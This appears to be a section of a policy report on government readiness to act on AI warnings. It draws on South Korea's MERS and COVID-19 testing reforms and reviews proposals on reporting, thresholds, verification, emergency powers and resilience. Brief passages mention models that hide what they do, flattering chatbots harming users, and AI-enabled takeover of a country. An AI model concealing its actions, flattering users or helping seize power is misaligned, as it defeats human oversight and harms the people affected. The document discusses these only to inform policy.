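A company that could get ready without a delay would do almost as well as one that waited. It could expect 20 + 42 × 0.9 = 57.8, so the delay adds only 0.2. The case for delay therefore depends on how long it takes to get ready. Suppose the chance of acting rises evenly from 20% to 90% over three years, and takeoff is one year away. Without a delay, the chance will have reached 43% by then, and the plan is worth 38.2. A one-year delay raises the plan's value to 43.2 and a two-year delay raises it to 46.8, even if researchers find nothing in that time.

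### South Korea's second warning

In May 2015 a businessman brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, home to South Korea and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected he had it. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) traces 153 of the country's 186 cases to five patients. At least 36 people died, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*.

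A shortage of tests made the outbreak worse. ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind* reports that sick people went from hospital to hospital looking for a diagnosis. At first only the national disease agency could test for the virus. Regional government laboratories joined on 30 May, commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. They had no approved test kits, so they had to work out which research products were safe to use.

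After the outbreak the government gave itself the power to approve unlicensed test kits in an emergency. It also set up emergency centres with epidemiologists on duty day and night, and a standing group in which officials and private experts worked together. The new system had its first real use in 2016, during the Zika epidemic. Park, Kim and Lee (2025) say in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* that officials needed about 60 days to approve kits and get private laboratories ready. In 2020 they did the same work for COVID-19 in ten days.

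The United States is a useful comparison because the two countries learned of their first COVID-19 cases on the same day, as The Nation reported.

| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First case | First case |
| 28 January | Agency invites makers of test kits to apply for emergency approval | |
| 4 February | First emergency approval of a test | First emergency approval of a test |
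| 7 February | 47 medical institutions start testing | |
| 24 February | | State and local laboratories plead for looser rules |
| 25 February | More than 35,000 people tested | 425 people tested |
| 20 March | More than 300,000 people tested | About 170,000 people tested |

The February totals come from a congressional hearing that Kim cites, and the March totals from Caixin Global's *Why South Korea Is Winning Its Covid-19 Fight* (2020). The United States has more than six times as many people as South Korea, so by 25 February South Korea had done about 500 times as much testing per person. Less than four weeks later, the ratio was about eleven. The United States was able to expand testing, but did so after the virus had spread.

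South Korea's early start on testing came just in time. On 18 February doctors identified the country's 31st patient, a member of a large church in the city of Daegu, and two days later officials began testing about 9,000 members. Park and colleagues estimate that by then the country could run up to 20,000 tests a day, ten times what government laboratories could run alone. At that rate, it could have repeated all its 2015 MERS tests in a little over two days.

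The United States and South Korea both had emergency approval laws and used them for a COVID-19 test on the same day. But Congress had passed the American law in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people after an attack. Nobody had practised using it to get hundreds of laboratories testing. Fortune (2020) reported that only 12 laboratories could test for the virus until late February. Some of the federal disease agency's early kits were faulty, and Reuters' *How Korea Trounced U.S. in Race to Test People for Coronavirus* describes laboratory directors who knew they could make their own but felt "hamstrung" by the rules.

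With vaccines, the positions were reversed, because each country had prepared for a repeat of its last emergency. Kim notes that the American law allowed new vaccines into mass use promptly, while South Korea, whose emergency rule covered only medical devices such as test kits, was much slower.

### How much did the reforms matter?

South Korean hospitals joined the testing effort 18 days after officials reported the first MERS case in 2015, and again 18 days after the first COVID-19 case in 2020. But by the time they joined in 2015, the virus had spread through several hospitals, while in 2020 the country still had no more than 30 patients. In 2020 the hospitals also started with kits that officials had already checked. The fall from 60 days to ten therefore probably overstates the improvement in speed since MERS, but the larger capacity and better kits were real gains.

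Other things besides the reforms helped South Korea. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* points to a public more willing to follow health advice than in 2015, a growing market for masks, plenty of hospital beds and new isolation wards. Memories of MERS may have changed people's behaviour as much as the reforms changed the government's. Park and colleagues, all three of whom work for the agency that led the response, think it would have taken much longer if the country had not had its own makers of test kits. It also helped that many of the early cases came from one church whose members officials could find.

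Italy was hit at about the same time as South Korea. It tested widely at first, then narrowed its testing. By mid-March, more than 1,000 people had died in Italy, compared with 67 in South Korea, according to the World Economic Forum's *Italy and South Korea were hit by coronavirus outbreaks* (2020). The difference fits the idea that capacity matters, but Italy's population is older and the virus may have spread there unnoticed for weeks.

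*COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts came to think even South Korea's preparations had fallen short. The government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases or made the disease agency independent of the health ministry.

The case is good evidence that a government can prepare one step of a response and then carry it out quickly. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the emergency power removed an obstacle for companies that wanted to sell tests. Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020) reported that officials called more than 20 of these companies to a meeting at Seoul's railway station in late January. After an AI warning, officials might instead have to tell companies to stop doing something profitable.

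### What the American proposals would prepare

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. They base this on four premises: AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did; nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them; a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

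They would make companies report on their models and their safety measures, protect employees who disclose dangers, and have outsiders audit companies' safety plans. Governments would also test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft. Most of this would place little burden on companies. Under an abandoned federal reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

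Preparation is often limited by a shortage of people rather than money. An expert who works on a useless measure for a year is unavailable for useful work during that time. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, which gives too little weight to this loss.

The Institute for Progress has a more specific plan for what happens after a warning. Officials would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research into safety, defences against misuse or serving customers. The institute does not argue that conditions already justify this. It recommends 23 preparatory measures, chosen to be cheap or useful even if the risks turn out to be small.

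| What a response needs | South Korea in 2020 | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| News reaches officials | A national network of testing laboratories | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Officials can judge the news | Epidemiologists on duty day and night | A federal AI centre with 184 staff |
| Somebody decides when to act | The agency's judgement, after four cases | Thresholds set in advance |
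| Somebody has the power to act | Emergency approval of test kits | Mostly left open |
| Rivals can check each other | Not needed | Technology to verify how companies use chips |
| People have practised | Zika in 2016 | Joint planning for the "day after" a jump in capability |

The federal centre already exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which is about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every 15 hours in 2026.

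The sources disagree about thresholds. Park and colleagues think officials can't rely on a fixed number of cases to decide when to expand testing, because the answer depends on the disease, the laboratories available and how worried people are. The Institute for Progress wants thresholds for AI because people disagree so much about what is coming. Those who expect no dramatic speed-up lose little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if there is one. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company with money at stake to argue that it is too early to act.

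But numerical definitions can go out of date quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions instead of fixing them in law.

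Verification may need the longest lead time. In the race models, companies were more likely to stop if they could see that their rivals had stopped too. Inspectors might measure a data centre's power use to infer what its chips are doing, or rerun a small sample of its work to check what the owner reported. None of these methods is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. Without better methods, the Institute for Progress warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". It proposes a government research programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests. The United States began Vela in 1959, four years before the treaty it helped to verify.

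### Readiness without power

Both proposals are weakest on the power to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers, although they accept that a real emergency might require the executive to act quickly. They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The Institute for Progress also wants to avoid creating an agency that somebody could misuse, and its guidelines would not be binding.

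This caution is reasonable, but it limits how much the proposals could raise the chance of acting on a warning. In the river and fishery cases, people often understood the problem years before they changed anything. A well-staffed CAISI might recognise a dangerous model at once and still have to wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. A government that wants to avoid permanent emergency powers could define a narrow power in advance, with a set trigger, an end date and court review. South Korea's rule was similarly narrow, covering only diagnostic devices.

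Winter and Bullock's fourth premise is also in tension with their opposition to slowing down. If institutions take years to build and takeoff might come sooner, governments may have to choose between delaying AI and facing it unprepared. In the three-year example above, the benefits of delay outweighed the harms. Winter and Bullock would reply that modest measures can pass now while a moratorium can't. That is a good reason to start with those measures, but it doesn't show that they will be finished in time.

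### Which problems can people leave to better AI?

If advanced AI goes well, it could solve many problems faster than people can today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered when it makes sense to wait for that help. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, may achieve little if AI will soon search much faster. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later.

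Waiting for stronger AI to help fails when the problem arrives first. A small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country, and it would then control the stronger AI that might have helped to undo the takeover. Waiting also fails when the opportunity to act closes early. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may last. Some steps, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a president, can also take years, however good the advice.

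Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of ending up with all the power that advanced AI brings might well prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because a fifth of something enormous is nearly as good as all of it and much better than nothing. Its rival could accept for the same reason. Once one side has won, it has little reason to share. More reaction time can't replace making such a bargain in advance, because the takeoff itself shows who is ahead.

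The paper also supports speeding some things up. If governments arrange secure access to AI advice early, officials can use it during a crisis instead of waiting for approval. Forethought also lists starting an intelligence explosion earlier as one way to slow it at its fastest, which is close to Altman's argument. A plan can therefore include both preparation and an early start, if the preparation can be finished in the time the early start allows.

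### The option to pass a law later

Real options economics can also support doing less. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that a regulator who holds back keeps the option to act when more is known. New laws may target the wrong problem and are hard to remove, so a law has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart adds that American officials can already draw on more than 500 AI-related rules, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers.

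Winter and Bullock agree with much of this. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But delaying a law keeps only the regulator's options open. Companies keep building and deploying AI in the meantime, and some of what they do may be irreversible.

In the earlier safeguard example, waiting to pay was better only if the company was more than about 88% likely to respond in time. Rinehart's argument requires a legislature that waits for evidence to have similar confidence that it can act on it. Reporting rules, expert staff and draft laws all raise that confidence, so people who want to delay substantive regulation have a strong reason to pay for preparation.

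Rinehart comes close to accepting this by saying that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". For an irreversible danger, though, detection helps only if it leads to prevention. Existing powers may also be slow, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

The same reasoning counts against banning new laws in advance. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock thought the moratorium would have destroyed options, because Congress was unlikely to repeal it or to replace the missing state rules soon.

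### If institutions set the pace

A different objection is that all these plans pay too much attention to how fast AI's capabilities grow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, even if AI discovers it in a day. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

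Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the reasoning in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. People can predict technical progress better than its social effects. Few expected flattering chatbots to harm some users, as they have, and the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. Institutions therefore need to be able to handle surprises, and preparing for one predicted disaster may leave them unready for another. South Korea's slow vaccine approvals support this point, and its hospital beds and isolation wards are good examples of general resilience.

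Resilience can also help without a warning. Suppose the company in the example still acts on only 20% of warnings, but better defences halve the damage from any disaster. Going in steps is then worth 80 − 30 × 0.86 = 54.2, nearly as much as the 57.8 it would get by acting on 90% of warnings. If no warnings appear, halving the damage is still worth 30. This is a strong argument for resilience, given the 2026 findings about models that hide what they do.

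The argument is less convincing for a takeover, because people who have lost control may not be able to recover. The 2025 guide also says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development is less of a concern. The July attack is evidence against this, because it happened during tests that included unreleased models. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, which suggests that AI research can't yet be fully automated. But METR's findings at Anthropic show that AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it.

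Slow institutions usefully delay the spread of AI through hospitals and power companies, but they also delay repairs to those organisations' software. Attackers may not have to wait for either. In August the Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left defenders about four months. It also argues that with better resilience, the danger would have to be greater before pacing became necessary. Resilience can therefore partly replace slowing AI down, but people have to build it before they need it, and replacing vulnerable software across a whole economy takes years.
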